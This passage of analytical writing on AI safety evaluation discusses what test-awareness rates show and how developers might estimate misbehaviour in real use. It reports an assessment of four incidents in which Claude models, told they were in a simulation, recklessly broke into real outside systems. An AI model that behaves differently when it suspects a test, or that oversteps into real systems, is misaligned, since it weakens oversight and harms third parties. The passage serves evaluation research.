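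The 96% figure does not measure how misleading the test was, because a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested, dismiss it and behave as it would anyway. The model may also have the same suspicion during real use, which would make the test more like deployment than the figure suggests. A low figure would not be fully reassuring either, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

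Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may do things in a supposed simulation that it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A laboratory therefore can't assume that test results always make a model look safer than it is.

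These incidents give a rare view of what models do outside a closed test, but they can't be used to estimate a rate of misbehaviour, since they came to light because something had gone wrong. To estimate a rate, a developer would need to review a random sample of real use, with protection for users' privacy, and score it by the same rules as the test. The developer could also use real tasks as test scenarios, which would remove many of the cues that let a model recognise a test. If the rates in the test and in real use differed, the developer could read the conversations to see whether the cause was the model's suspicion that it was being tested, the choice of scenarios or the scorer.
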